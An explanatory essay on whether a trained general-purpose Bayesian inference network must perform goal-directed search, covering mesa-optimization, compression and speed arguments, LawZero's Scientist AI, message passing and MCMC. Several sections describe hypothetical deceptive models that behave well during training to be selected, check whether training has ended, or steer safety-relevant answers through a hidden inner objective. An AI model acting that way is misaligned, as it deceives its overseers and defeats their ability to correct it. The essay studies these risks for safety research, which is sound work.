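# Why a general-purpose inference procedure need not be goal-directed search

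## Posteriors, search and the worry about hidden goals

Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for revising probabilities based on evidence. Engineers can now train a neural network on many simulated problems so that it takes in new evidence and outputs probabilities almost at once. A network that handles a wide enough range of problems cannot have stored every answer, so it must have learned some general procedure for computing them. AI safety researchers disagree about what that procedure is likely to be. Some expect training to favour short, general procedures that work by internal search, generating options and keeping those that score best on some objective. Such a network would contain an objective that nobody wrote down. Others hold that computing probabilities is different from search and does not give a network any aims.

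### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose 1% of the people in a town have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who do not. A doctor tests a randomly chosen resident, and the result is positive. How likely is it that the resident has the disease?

The 1% is the prior, the probability of illness before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis: 90% if the resident is ill, 5% if not. The posterior is the probability of illness after the doctor has taken the result into account. Out of 10,000 residents, 100 have the disease and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy residents, 495 also test positive. So 90 of the 585 positive results come from people who are ill, and the posterior is about 15%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood,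 then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

A query is a question for an inference procedure, together with the relevant evidence. In a specialist clinic where a fifth of the patients have the disease, the same positive result gives a probability of disease of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. A table of stored answers would need separate entries for the town and the clinic, whereas Bayes' rule gives both answers with the same few operations.

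The hypotheses can also be whole theories of how the world works, as in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). There, a theory's prior falls exponentially with its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets more weight. Answering a question then means averaging the predictions of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior. There are far too many theories to do this exactly, so any real system has to approximate.

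### Amortized inference

Exact posteriors often take too much computation, even for modest problems. One common remedy, variational inference, adjusts the parameters of a family of simple distributions until it finds the member closest to the true posterior. However, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains, each new observation requires a completely new optimization. Amortized inference instead trains a single network on many problems so that it can later map evidence directly to an approximate posterior. The term comes from finance: as *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) describes it, most of the computation happens upfront, during training, and each later posterior requires little. According to *Posterior SBC* (2025), inference on a new dataset typically takes well under a second.

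Training of this kind does not require anyone to work out the correct posteriors beforehand. In the case of the town, a simulator would generate imaginary residents, drawing each one's state of health from the prior and then a test result from the likelihood. The network receives only the test result and outputs a probability q that the resident is ill. Its score is log q if the resident is in fact ill and log(1 − q) if not. Over 10,000 residents, the positive results contribute about

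90 log q + 495 log(1 − q),

and this expression reaches its maximum at exactly q = 90/585, which is the posterior. A network that scores as well as possible therefore outputs posteriors, although no training example contained one. The same score with its sign reversed is log loss. It is an epistemic objective: it measures only how well beliefs fit the evidence, and the effects of announcing those beliefs do not enter into it.

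Most amortized networks serve one statistical model, so changing the prior or likelihood can require retraining. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) introduces a network that takes a description of the model as part of its input. The network has 4.55 million parameters, far fewer than a language model. It was trained on problems with 1 to 16 unknown quantities and up to 256 observations, with three types of prior and several types of likelihood. It turns the prior and each observation into an array of numbers, passes information between the arrays, adds them together, and converts the sum into a bell-shaped approximate posterior. It does this in one pass, without optimizing for the individual problem. Its accuracy was competitive with that of NUTS, a widely used algorithm that samples each posterior afresh, and it needed much less computation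 per problem. With a correction step that reweights samples from its output, the network matched much longer NUTS runs.

Ko and Domke's network is a modest example of a general-purpose inference procedure, meaning one algorithm that turns evidence and a question into a posterior across a wide family of problems. But a new type of likelihood needs a small additional module, and a bell curve cannot represent every posterior. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that, for the whole approach, the approximation is valid only over the range of cases that the training simulator covers. Generality is a matter of degree, and handling a few families of statistical model is far from answering arbitrary questions in English.

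### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The worry about hidden goals is based on this definition.

The definition has three requirements. The system must have candidates, such as possible outputs, plans or strategies. It must store an objective that assigns each candidate a score. It must then use the scores to choose among the candidates. A car's route planner meets all three requirements. It generates routes, estimates the travel time of each, and displays the fastest.

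Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and its behaviour alone is not enough to tell. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no algorithm. The optimizer in this case is the person who searched through possible designs. They say much the same of neural networks that classify images, which are optimized by training for low error but do not in general perform any optimization themselves.

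Training might sometimes, however, produce a network that itself runs an optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's own objective only has to have produced good results during training. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective may be to reach doors or to reach red things, since both lead to the same behavior in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might head competently for the furniture.

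A program can perform search without having the kind of hidden goal that causes worry, as the medical example shows. Bayes' rule, applied to the test result, outputs a probability for each hypothesis and doesn't select among them. A program that compares 500 diseases and reports only the most probable one performs search, with diseases as candidates and posterior probability as the objective. But that objective is epistemic, and the result depends only on the evidence and the question. A different program might predict how the patient would react to various possible reports, then print the one most likely to bring the patient back for more tests. This is goal-directed search, because the candidates are outputs, actions or plans, and the objective scores their effects. The probability this program prints depends on something beyond the query, namely what printing it would cause.

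Hubinger and colleagues were cautious about the link between search and goals. They were concerned about systems that push the world in some coherent but unsafe direction, and they assumed that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives. They called this assumption reasonable, but added in a footnote that search might turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Direct and amortized optimization

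*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, extends the vocabulary of amortized inference to optimization in general. A direct optimizer computes each response when it is needed. The classic example is a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves and picks the best, and more computing time lets it look further ahead. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from situations to good responses, using a dataset of earlier solutions, and applies that mapping to new cases.

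A reader of the essay offered a tidy way to write the difference. If A is the set of available responses and L is the loss, a direct optimizer computes

g(x) = argmin L(y), over all y in A,

each time it meets a situation x. An amortized optimizer computes g(x) = f(x; φ*), where φ* is the setting of the network's parameters that gave the lowest average loss on the training examples. Both formulas contain a minimization. In the amortized case it is over before the new situation arrives.

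On Conjecture's account, a direct chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized one needs millions of games to learn from. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to its problem, while an amortized optimizer arrives at the posterior over solutions given its training data. Conjecture therefore expects amortized systems to stay closer to their past behaviour and to be easier to make safe, but also expects advanced AI to mix the two methods, as game-playing systems such as AlphaGo already do.

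One reader objected that a "direct optimizer" sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer, and the objection is mostly right. Both terms describe a system that picks outputs by scoring them against an objective. A mesa-optimizer is by definition a product of training, whereas a programmer can also write a direct optimizer by hand. A trained network that performs direct optimization is therefore a mesa-optimizer.

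The term "amortized" offers limited reassurance because it describes how a network acquired its ability to answer, without specifying what it computes from input to output. For some problems, the best learned mapping might include a search. Conjecture acknowledges this in a postscript, where it recasts the question of mesa-optimizers as whether amortized training tends to create direct optimizers inside the network. It thought this difficult in networks that run a fixed number of steps, but a commenter replied that nobody knows enough about what direct optimizers require to be confident of that. Another commenter objected that modelling a distribution does not guarantee harmlessness, because "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". A third warned against the opposite mistake of inferring search from behaviour, since a network might have learned rules of thumb that look purposeful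 without searching for anything.

### A predictor without aims of its own

At least one major safety proposal depends on how this dispute is resolved. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero and elsewhere are developing the Scientist AI, which they intend to be very knowledgeable but have no goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system centred on a trained network called the Predictor. Given a context x and a statement y, the Predictor estimates the posterior probability that y is true given x. It is trained to approximate the posterior that follows from a broad prior over causal explanations and a fixed dataset. That dataset records most text as a claim by some source rather than as a fact, so that the goals people express become evidence to explain rather than drives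 to copy. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. It can answer in a single pass or average over intermediate statements proposed by a companion model, the Explainer. Its training is meant to be consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of its deployed answers are never used to reward, rank or select the model. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "disinterested". It should still be able to forecast what scheming people or machines will do, and even what its own answers will cause. Separate, inspectable code makes any decisions to act, and can use the Predictor's estimates of harm to block dangerous actions.

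The argument for expecting such a network to lack goals starts with its training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which set out the original proposal, defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. On this view, a classifier trained on log likelihood has no such preference, but one that artificially counts a certain class double does have one.

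That argument is sound about the objective. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns the algorithm that the trained network runs, and a network could earn an excellent log score with an algorithm that has its own preferences. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for general readers, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that the network starts out random, without coherent goals, and moves towards an ideal scientist who also has none, but could acquire goals in the middle of training. Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimizer could in principle exist in the Predictor's weights, giving coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that this would take a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare among possible Predictors. If pressure for short, general solutions favours internal search, the breadth that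 makes the Predictor useful could also make an inner optimizer more likely.

The seriousness of this worry depends on whether pressure for short, general solutions produces search or only inference, and on what else the resulting procedure would need before it had goals that extend beyond the query.

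## The case that compression favours learned search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect that training might produce a network that searches. A search routine can handle a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. It can also take far fewer bits to write down than the behaviour it produces. Both reasons get stronger as tasks become more varied, so they matter for a network that is meant to answer almost any question.

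### Varied tasks

Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, need no search because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess is harder, and in 2019 the best algorithms for chess, Go and shogi combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network trained to play chess well without that help would have to learn something like a tree search itself.

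The argument starts from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of selection, wherever the selection happens. Each bit of selection halves the set of remaining possibilities, so picking one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do the selection in advance (amortized optimization), or the network can do it at run time (direct optimization).

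This part of the paper also appeared online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and many of the best objections are in the comments there. One reader asked how often gradient descent, the standard training method, halves anything, since it only nudges a network's parameters towards lower error. In reply, someone suggested asking what fraction of all possible parameter settings score at least as well as the trained network. If one in a million does, training has supplied about 20 bits. They admitted that this calculation is not strictly legitimate, because the space of settings is continuous and infinite.

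Rules of thumb fixed during training must work for every task the network might meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the present task, and it can do so the first time that task comes up. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which had to spread its tuning over a vast range of conditions. Plants rely on simple responses that evolution tuned directly. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what they perceive, and humans do well even in places unlike any their ancestors knew.

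### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues also put the argument in a formula. Suppose there are N tasks, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of selection in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Part of this can go into building a search routine that performs x bits of selection at run time, at a cost of f(x). The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and the N tasks have to share them. The tasks don't have to share the search routine's output, because it runs afresh on each one and contributes all x bits every time. Each task therefore benefits from

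(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total as large as possible, without spending more than P.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x, each bit of run-time selection uses 50 bits of training. The total becomes 1,000/N + x(1 − 50/N), and x can be at most 20. With 10 tasks, pure tuning gives each task 100 bits, while putting everything into run-time search gives it 20. With 100 tasks, pure tuning gives 10 bits and search still gives 20. The crossover is at N = 50, where every division of effort gives 20.

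The result is all or nothing because each run-time bit takes the same amount of training. If further bits require more training, a mixture of search and tuning can do better than either alone. With f(x) = 2.5x² and 50 tasks, ten bits of search take 250 bits of training and leave 750 for tuning, or 15 per task. Each task then gets 25 bits in total, compared with 20 at either extreme. With a curve like this one, the best amount of search is the point where one more bit would take N bits of training, one for each task, so more tasks still favour more search.

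Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that their model relies on many questionable assumptions. One is that building an optimizer takes about the same effort however many tasks there are, since optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter called this "blatantly false" for any realistic optimizer, because a practical search routine needs knowledge of its domain to avoid repeating work already done in training, and useful shortcuts vary between domains. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is very hard in general, but easy if every link is one-way and no route loops back on itself. A co-author agreed that the effort would vary, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they require. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly".

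The model's conclusion depends heavily on this point. Suppose the number of bits needed to produce each run-time bit rises in proportion to the number of tasks, so that f(x) = 5Nx. With 10 tasks, this gives the same 50x as before. The total is now 1,000/N − 4x, which is largest at x = 0 for any number of tasks.

The assumption that every task needs its own policy is also doubtful. Another commenter pointed to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that did well on many different tasks with a single policy, predicting text. Tasks that share a policy don't have to divide up the tuning, so if 100 tasks could all use one policy, each would get the full 1,000 bits of tuning. This matters for probability questions because very different queries can all use Bayes' rule.

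A related argument does not depend on the tasks being so different. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah expected developers to train advanced AI on a huge variety of tasks. Gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so he thought any sophisticated learning would have to come from a mesa-optimizer that training had produced. He estimated a chance of about 70% that human-level AI would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived soon and by essentially current techniques.

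### Rules of thumb and the hash game

Even where search would help, a network may not be able to search well. One critic in the comments argued that search generalizes only if the system can accurately identify its options, predict what each would lead to, and judge how good the results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has a perfect simulator because programmers gave it the rules. The leading systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had no such simulator and did not use AlphaZero's approach. As far as anyone could tell, most of the optimization behind their play happened during training.

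The critic claimed more broadly that a large enough network could play chess well using only an enormous collection of rules of thumb. One of the authors believed that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman. The author also suspected that AlphaZero's network was already doing some search internally, and would need to do more to match the full program. But the critic thought that if the network was doing something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training might stop doing it.

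Someone else then proposed a game for which rules of thumb seem useless. It starts with an empty string. On each turn a player adds A or B to the end, and the SHA-256 hash of the result replaces the string. A hash is a code that changes unpredictably when even one letter of the input changes. After ten turns, player 1 wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1. Nothing about the current string suggests which letter is better, so the only obvious way to choose well is to calculate where each choice leads.

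There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible games, few enough for a network to memorize. A one-player version that starts from a random string is impractical to memorize. A player who picks letters blindly will win about half the time, while one who tests whole sequences before playing will need about two tests on average to find a winning sequence and will almost never find that all 1,024 lose.

The critic accepted the example but replied that the claim was about "realistic" tasks, while admitting to having no definition of these. The critic later became less sure of the example, thinking that a neural network might play the one-player game with some accuracy without memorizing it. The hash game is still good evidence that rules of thumb are not enough for every task, but it was designed to have no patterns to exploit, and it is short enough to search completely. Cohen, in *purely tactical games*,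 describes a similar contest in which each side chooses 64 bits. No computer could search all 2¹²⁸ possible games, and no one can see the significance of the first moves until near the end.

Learning may be a more realistic test. Another commenter suggested that machine learning seems hard to do without search, an idea that came partly from watching a child play logic puzzles. The child began each new game with trial and error, gradually came to recognize solutions, and returned to trial and error when the puzzles got harder. The critic agreed that this looked like search, but said that such search depends on having a good model of the puzzle, which learners usually lack. The critic also said that humans learn reasonably well without search, at least on a strict definition of it, and so do systems produced by meta-learning, which trains a network on many learning problems so that it gets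 better at learning.

The critic also doubted that a broadly capable network would have one clear objective. Humans are capable in many situations, but they often do not know what their goals are and sometimes change them. A network with similarly unclear goals would not fit the usual picture of a mesa-optimizer, which has an objective and a separate set of skills for pursuing it. The critic thought such a network could be either safer or more dangerous.

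### Search as a short description

The compression argument assumes that training tends to favour simple algorithms. A good policy for a difficult task may be very complicated. Writing down the right move for every chess position would take an astronomical number of bits, but a tree search with some rules for judging positions is fairly short and produces a move in any position. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer a "highly-compressed version" of the policy it produces. Compression only helps if the task has some structure, so a network that has to learn random labels is unlikely to benefit.

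Their maze example extends the argument to a single task. Suppose a network has to output the route through one maze, and the route has 10,000 left-or-right turns. Recording the turns takes 10,000 bits. If a general path-finding program takes 4,000 bits, strong enough pressure for short descriptions would favour it, producing a network that can solve any maze after training on only one. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested making mesa-optimizers less likely by keeping AI systems to narrow tasks, but the maze example shows why this might not always work.

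Hubinger's follow-up essay, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, extended the argument from search to hidden goals. Many short programs combine a powerful optimizer with a very simple objective, and the simplest program that succeeds at a complex enough task is probably one of them. Many of these optimizers would perform well in training because they would benefit from being selected, for example by being able to pursue their own objectives later. Most simple objectives are not the one the designers intended. The simplest successful program is therefore unlikely to be safe. Hubinger added that this does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning, where training does not select the shortest program.

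### Networks trained only to predict

*Risks from Learned Optimization* was mostly about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. One commenter pointed out that a pure predictor might also become a mesa-optimizer if its training data were diverse enough, and worried that researchers would overlook this because it is counterintuitive.

Suppose a network has to predict the rest of a surveillance video from its first part. A model of the world, which need not have any goals, seems to be enough for this, but a detailed model of a particular building and the people in it takes a lot of bits. A program that worked out those details from the footage at run time might be much shorter. If that program were an optimizer, pressure for short descriptions would favour it over the finished model. An optimizer might also be more likely because more of them would work. Perhaps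 only one model fits the facts well, whereas optimizers with many different goals could all build that model in order to make good predictions.

Training also scores the network only on the video it predicts or the answer it gives, not directly on its model of the world. The network must therefore find the relevant facts in that model and turn them into pixels or words. For complicated questions, that step might require general problem-solving.

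This argument has several problems. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error immediately, so parts of a world model and simple rules of thumb would appear long before a complete optimizer could. Training can also draw on the whole dataset, while an optimizer at run time has only one video and the knowledge training has already built in. Working out a model and then using it also takes longer than using one that is already there. The argument also relies on the assumption that the short program would be an optimizer and not simply an inference procedure.

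Predicting people is a special case because it involves reasoning about how they pursue their goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. A commenter tested this claim by replacing optimization with other processes. Being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize. Arithmetic is less clear, since the rules might carry over even if the machinery for abstract reasoning does not. Optimization may be closer to arithmetic, but a system could still have the machinery to optimize without using it to pursue a goal of its own. Another commenter noted that a policy that uses optimization to predict people contains an optimizer but is not necessarily one itself. This distinction is essential for a predictor like LawZero's, which is supposed to forecast scheming without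 taking part in it.

### The cost of running a search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from August 2022, raises a different objection to the compression argument, which is that description length ignores how long a program runs. Bogosort, for example, shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Its description is very short, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. According to the post, human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, which leads them to expect search elsewhere.

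A neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory for each answer. In the post's illustration, it can take at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimises the parameters to give the best approximate answers within those limits. Every candidate that a search evaluates uses computation that could have been used to run a better policy directly. An algorithm with a short description saves no parameters, because the network has the same number whatever it computes. The post concludes that training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead of search.

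The post allows for exceptions. In randomized mazes, for example, there may be no shortcuts to learn, so search would carry little or no penalty and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favour it. Evolution is also a poor guide to gradient descent, because evolution had to pass the brain's design through a relatively small genome, while gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly. The argument applies only to search, so a network might still pursue a target as a thermostat does, by comparing the current state with the desired one and acting on the difference.

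Readers also disagreed about whether gradient descent favours short descriptions. One argued that simple behaviours occupy a larger share of the possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to reach them. The post's author replied that training favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which is different from having a short description. For instance, if a network is just a square table of numbers, the shortest description of what it does is usually the table itself.

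John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed with the post's conclusion. Wentworth had earlier written that a collection of situation-specific rules is probably not what gets learned, because an explicit search with a simple objective is so much more compact. Two days after the post appeared, Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that search need not mean trying one option after another. Wentworth defined a general-purpose search as one that takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a search can also break a problem into parts. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for a route to Sacramento, using the same method on the smaller problem. Rules of thumb that work for many goals would save more effort. Human experts mostly think about subproblems and analogies, and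 test few complete solutions.

This answers much of the objection about the resources search requires, but it changes the conclusion. The post's author replied that considering a few dozen possibilities is not much of a search. Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations, calculates the answer without considering alternatives, yet it seems to fit a definition based on solving problems. Another reader thought that even lookup tables would qualify. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that work only on a few problems, and that general problem-solving is what matters for the argument about mesa-optimizers. *Searching for Search*, an essay published later that year, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is" once one tries to describe the whole class of worrying computations.

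The two sides' claims were therefore partly compatible. Training could favour general problem-solving and still be unlikely to produce a procedure that scores large numbers of candidates. But even a network that solves many kinds of problem is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense unless it has an internal objective.

### Penalizing running time

If short descriptions favour search and limited time discourages it, developers might try to prevent mesa-optimizers by rewarding speed. Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to help, because more of the work would then happen during training. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could never be a mesa-optimizer.

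There was a similar hope that rewarding speed would select against deception. A deceptive model behaves well in training only so that it gets selected, so it has to use some computation to check whether training is over. An honest model can skip the check and run faster. Rewarding speed might therefore solve inner alignment, which Hubinger described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as aligning the objective a model pursues with the one its designers used in training.

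Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* explains why this may fail. Suppose each task is of the form "classify this image, given these training examples". With enough such tasks, the fastest approach may be to run a learning algorithm on the examples, so the smallest circuit would contain one. That algorithm would find a model quickly, but the model need not be the fastest available. It might be the simplest instead, and it might be deceptive. The essay then combines all the tasks into one, in which the starting point determines which of the original tasks comes up. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same as before, so if it behaves deceptively on any of the original tasks, it also does so on the combined task.

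One commenter asked why the fastest circuit would learn a policy when it could identify the task and apply the best policy, already built in. Hubinger replied that a table of solutions grows with every new task, while a learning algorithm does not. Something like gradient descent, for example, would be hard to beat at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter still thought that learning is for cases where one doesn't know enough to write down good rules, and that the fastest solution would combine such rules.

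Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit performs search. It would work for any other property that the circuit shows on one of the tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said that the discussion of search was meant to make its assumptions plausible. The result shows that if the fastest program for a varied set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, a preference for speed will not remove the deception, but it gives no independent evidence that fast programs search.

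## How general algorithms compute posteriors without choosing a best candidate

The compression argument favours short algorithms that work on many tasks. Search is one such algorithm, but scientists have used others to compute posteriors since the 1950s. A network that learned something like one of these could answer many kinds of queries without being an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it. Their definition requires candidates, a stored objective that scores them, and a choice based on the scores.

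Inference algorithms differ in how far they depart from that pattern. Message passing involves no objective and no choice among candidates. Sampling scores candidates but is not designed to find the best one. The same regression answer can come from a simple formula or from gradient descent, which is harder to classify.

### Message passing on a tree

Suppose a boiler is off 40% of the time. When it is off, the radiator is always cold. When it is on, the radiator is still cold half the time because a thermostat closes the valve. If someone finds the radiator cold, how likely is it that the boiler is off?

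In 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, introduced an algorithm that answers such questions in networks of many variables. Each variable is a node, and a link joins two nodes when one variable directly influences the other. Here X is the boiler (0 for off, 1 for on) and Y is the radiator (0 for cold, 1 for warm). The network stores three facts about them:

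P(X=0) = 0.4

P(Y=0 given X=0) = 1

P(Y=0 given X=1) = 0.5

Nodes exchange messages, which are short lists of numbers. For each state of X, the message from Y to X contains the probability of the evidence on Y's side of the link if X is in that state.

Before anyone touches the radiator, there is no evidence on Y's side. The radiator could be cold or warm, so the algorithm adds the probabilities of both:

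if X=0: 1 + 0 = 1

if X=1: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

Y therefore sends X the message (1, 1). To find the belief in X, the algorithm multiplies the prior (0.4, 0.6) by this message, entry by entry, and gets (0.4, 0.6) again. This is correct because an unchecked radiator gives no information about the boiler.

When someone finds the radiator cold, the terms for a warm radiator drop out and the message becomes (1, 0.5). Multiplying it by the prior gives (0.4, 0.3). These add up to 0.7, so dividing by 0.7 gives the posterior (4/7, 3/7). The probability that the boiler is off has risen from 40% to about 57%. If the radiator were warm, the message would be (0, 0.5) and the boiler would certainly be on. The algorithm is usually called sum-product because it sums over unobserved states and multiplies the messages.

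A second radiator has the same probabilities, but nobody has checked it. Because the first one is cold, the probability that the second is cold rises from 70% to 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 0.5, or about 79%. If the second radiator's node sent that 79% back to the boiler as if it were new evidence, the probability that the boiler is off would rise, which would make the second radiator even more likely to be cold, and so on without end.

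Pearl prevented this by keeping the evidence that travels up a link separate from the evidence that travels down it. The boiler's message to the second radiator leaves out anything that came from that radiator. The radiator sends back (1, 1) until someone checks it, however likely it is to be cold, so the posterior probability that the boiler is off stays at 4/7. If someone then finds the second radiator cold too, its message becomes (1, 0.5), the products become 0.4 and 0.15, and the posterior rises to 8/11, or about 73%.

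The same operations work on any tree, a network with only one path between any two nodes. The variables can have any number of states, and the tables can contain any probabilities. Pearl imagined a separate processor at each node, with no central supervisor. The processors can update in any order, even at random, and they settle on the exact posteriors. Each update at a node with n states and m children takes 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications, or 16 for a two-state variable with two children.

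In a chain of 100 two-state variables, passing messages along the chain takes about 400 multiplications to find the posterior of the last variable, while listing every combination of the other 99 would require adding up 2⁹⁹ terms, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Many AI researchers at the time thought that a practical reasoning system would have to distort or ignore some of the rules of probability, a view Pearl called a myth.

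In networks with loops, the same operations may never settle or may settle on the wrong probabilities, and exact methods can take much more computation.

Sum-product stores no objective, and running it longer doesn't produce a "better" hypothesis. The message (1, 0.5) records how well each state of the boiler explains the cold radiator, a little like a scorecard, but the algorithm uses both numbers and returns a probability for each state. It eliminates a state only if the evidence makes that state impossible.

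Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, distinguishes belief updating, which gives every hypothesis a degree of belief, from belief revision, which commits to the one combination of hypotheses that best explains the evidence. People often revise beliefs this way in everyday life. Someone who finds no cereal in the cupboard may conclude that Mary finished it at breakfast, without attaching a probability to the idea.

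The paper's main example is a circuit whose output is on only if all three of its inputs are on. The output is off, but a check shows that the second input is on. The fault must therefore be in the first input, the third input, or both. Suppose the first input fails 10% of the time and the third fails 20% of the time, independently. At least one of them fails 28% of the time, so given that something has failed, the probabilities are:

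only the first input: 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.28 ≈ 29%

only the third input: 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 64%

both inputs: 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 7%

The best single explanation is that only the third input failed. Belief updating instead gives a probability of about 71% that the third input has failed and 36% that the first has. These add up to more than 100% because both may have failed. A technician who heard only the best explanation would have no reason to check the first input, despite the 36% chance that it is faulty.

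On a network without loops, almost the same algorithm can do both tasks, using sums to update beliefs and maxima to find the best explanation. But belief updating does not require finding the best explanation first, and its output contains information that the best explanation leaves out.

### Sampling in proportion to probability

Message passing works best when the variables have a few states each and the links between them form no loops. Scientists often have models with many unknown quantities that can take any value, and they may not be able to write down the posterior in full. *Data analysis recipes* (Hogg and Foreman-Mackey, 2017) explains Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that still works in such cases. A program moves from one hypothesis to another so that, in the long run, the time it spends on each is proportional to its posterior probability.

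The simplest version is the Metropolis rule, which dates from 1953. It needs a function f that gives the prior times the likelihood for any hypothesis, and a way to propose a move from one hypothesis to another. In the basic version, a move from A to B is as likely to come up as a move from B to A. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a new hypothesis.
2. Divide the new hypothesis's value of f by the current one's.
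3. If the ratio is 1 or more, move. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
4. Record the current hypothesis, even if it is the same as before.

The program needs only the ratios of the posterior probabilities. The total that Bayes' rule divides by, which is usually extremely hard to calculate, cancels out in these ratios.

Suppose there are only two candidate weather models, A and B. For A, the prior times the likelihood is 0.08, and for B it is 0.02, so their posteriors are 0.8 and 0.2. The program always proposes switching to the other model. From B, the ratio is 0.08/0.02 = 4, so it always moves to A. From A, the ratio is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, so it moves to B a quarter of the time. On average, the program stays on A for four steps and on B for one, so it spends a fifth of its time on B, the worse hypothesis.

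If the program starts on B, the probability that it is on A after each of the next four steps is 1, then 0.75, then 0.8125, then about 0.797. The distance from 0.8 shrinks by three quarters each time. The probability settles at 0.8 because moves in the two directions then balance. If 100 copies of the program run at once, with 80 on A and 20 on B, then at the next step an average of 20 copies, a quarter of those on A, move to B, and all 20 on B move to A, so on average the numbers stay the same. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) proves that the same balance holds for every pair of hypotheses and any target distribution.

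A hill-climbing search that accepted only improvements would move to A at once and never leave. That would be right if the task were to name the most probable model, but it would give poor forecasts. Suppose A predicts a 10% chance of rain tomorrow and B predicts 90%. The correct forecast weights each model's prediction by its posterior: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. The hill climber's forecast would be 10%, while averaging over the Metropolis program's record would give about 26%, because the program spends about a fifth of its time on B.

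*Choosing the right MCMC sampler* (2026) introduces MCMC as a method that produces a sequence of related samples instead of a single best estimate.

*Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) distinguishes by purpose between optimization, which searches for the peak of a function, and sampling, which estimates the function's statistics, such as its mean or variance.

Hogg and Foreman-Mackey complain that many researchers use MCMC to search for good models or to find the best one, which they consider bad reasons to use it. "MCMC is a sampler," they write, and anyone who wants the optimum should use an optimizer. In their view, samples are useful only for calculating averages of one kind or another, so they recommend reporting the mean, the median or a range, and advise against reporting the peak. Averages also make it easy to ignore unknowns that don't matter to the question. If a model has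 20 unknown quantities and the query concerns one, the program can drop the other 19 from each sample.

Their complaint also shows why the distinction is not sharp. Researchers use MCMC as an optimizer because it partly works as one, spending most of its time near very good models. It also usually starts far from these models and takes a while to reach a region of high probability, so users throw away the early samples. During that period, it behaves much like a hill climber.

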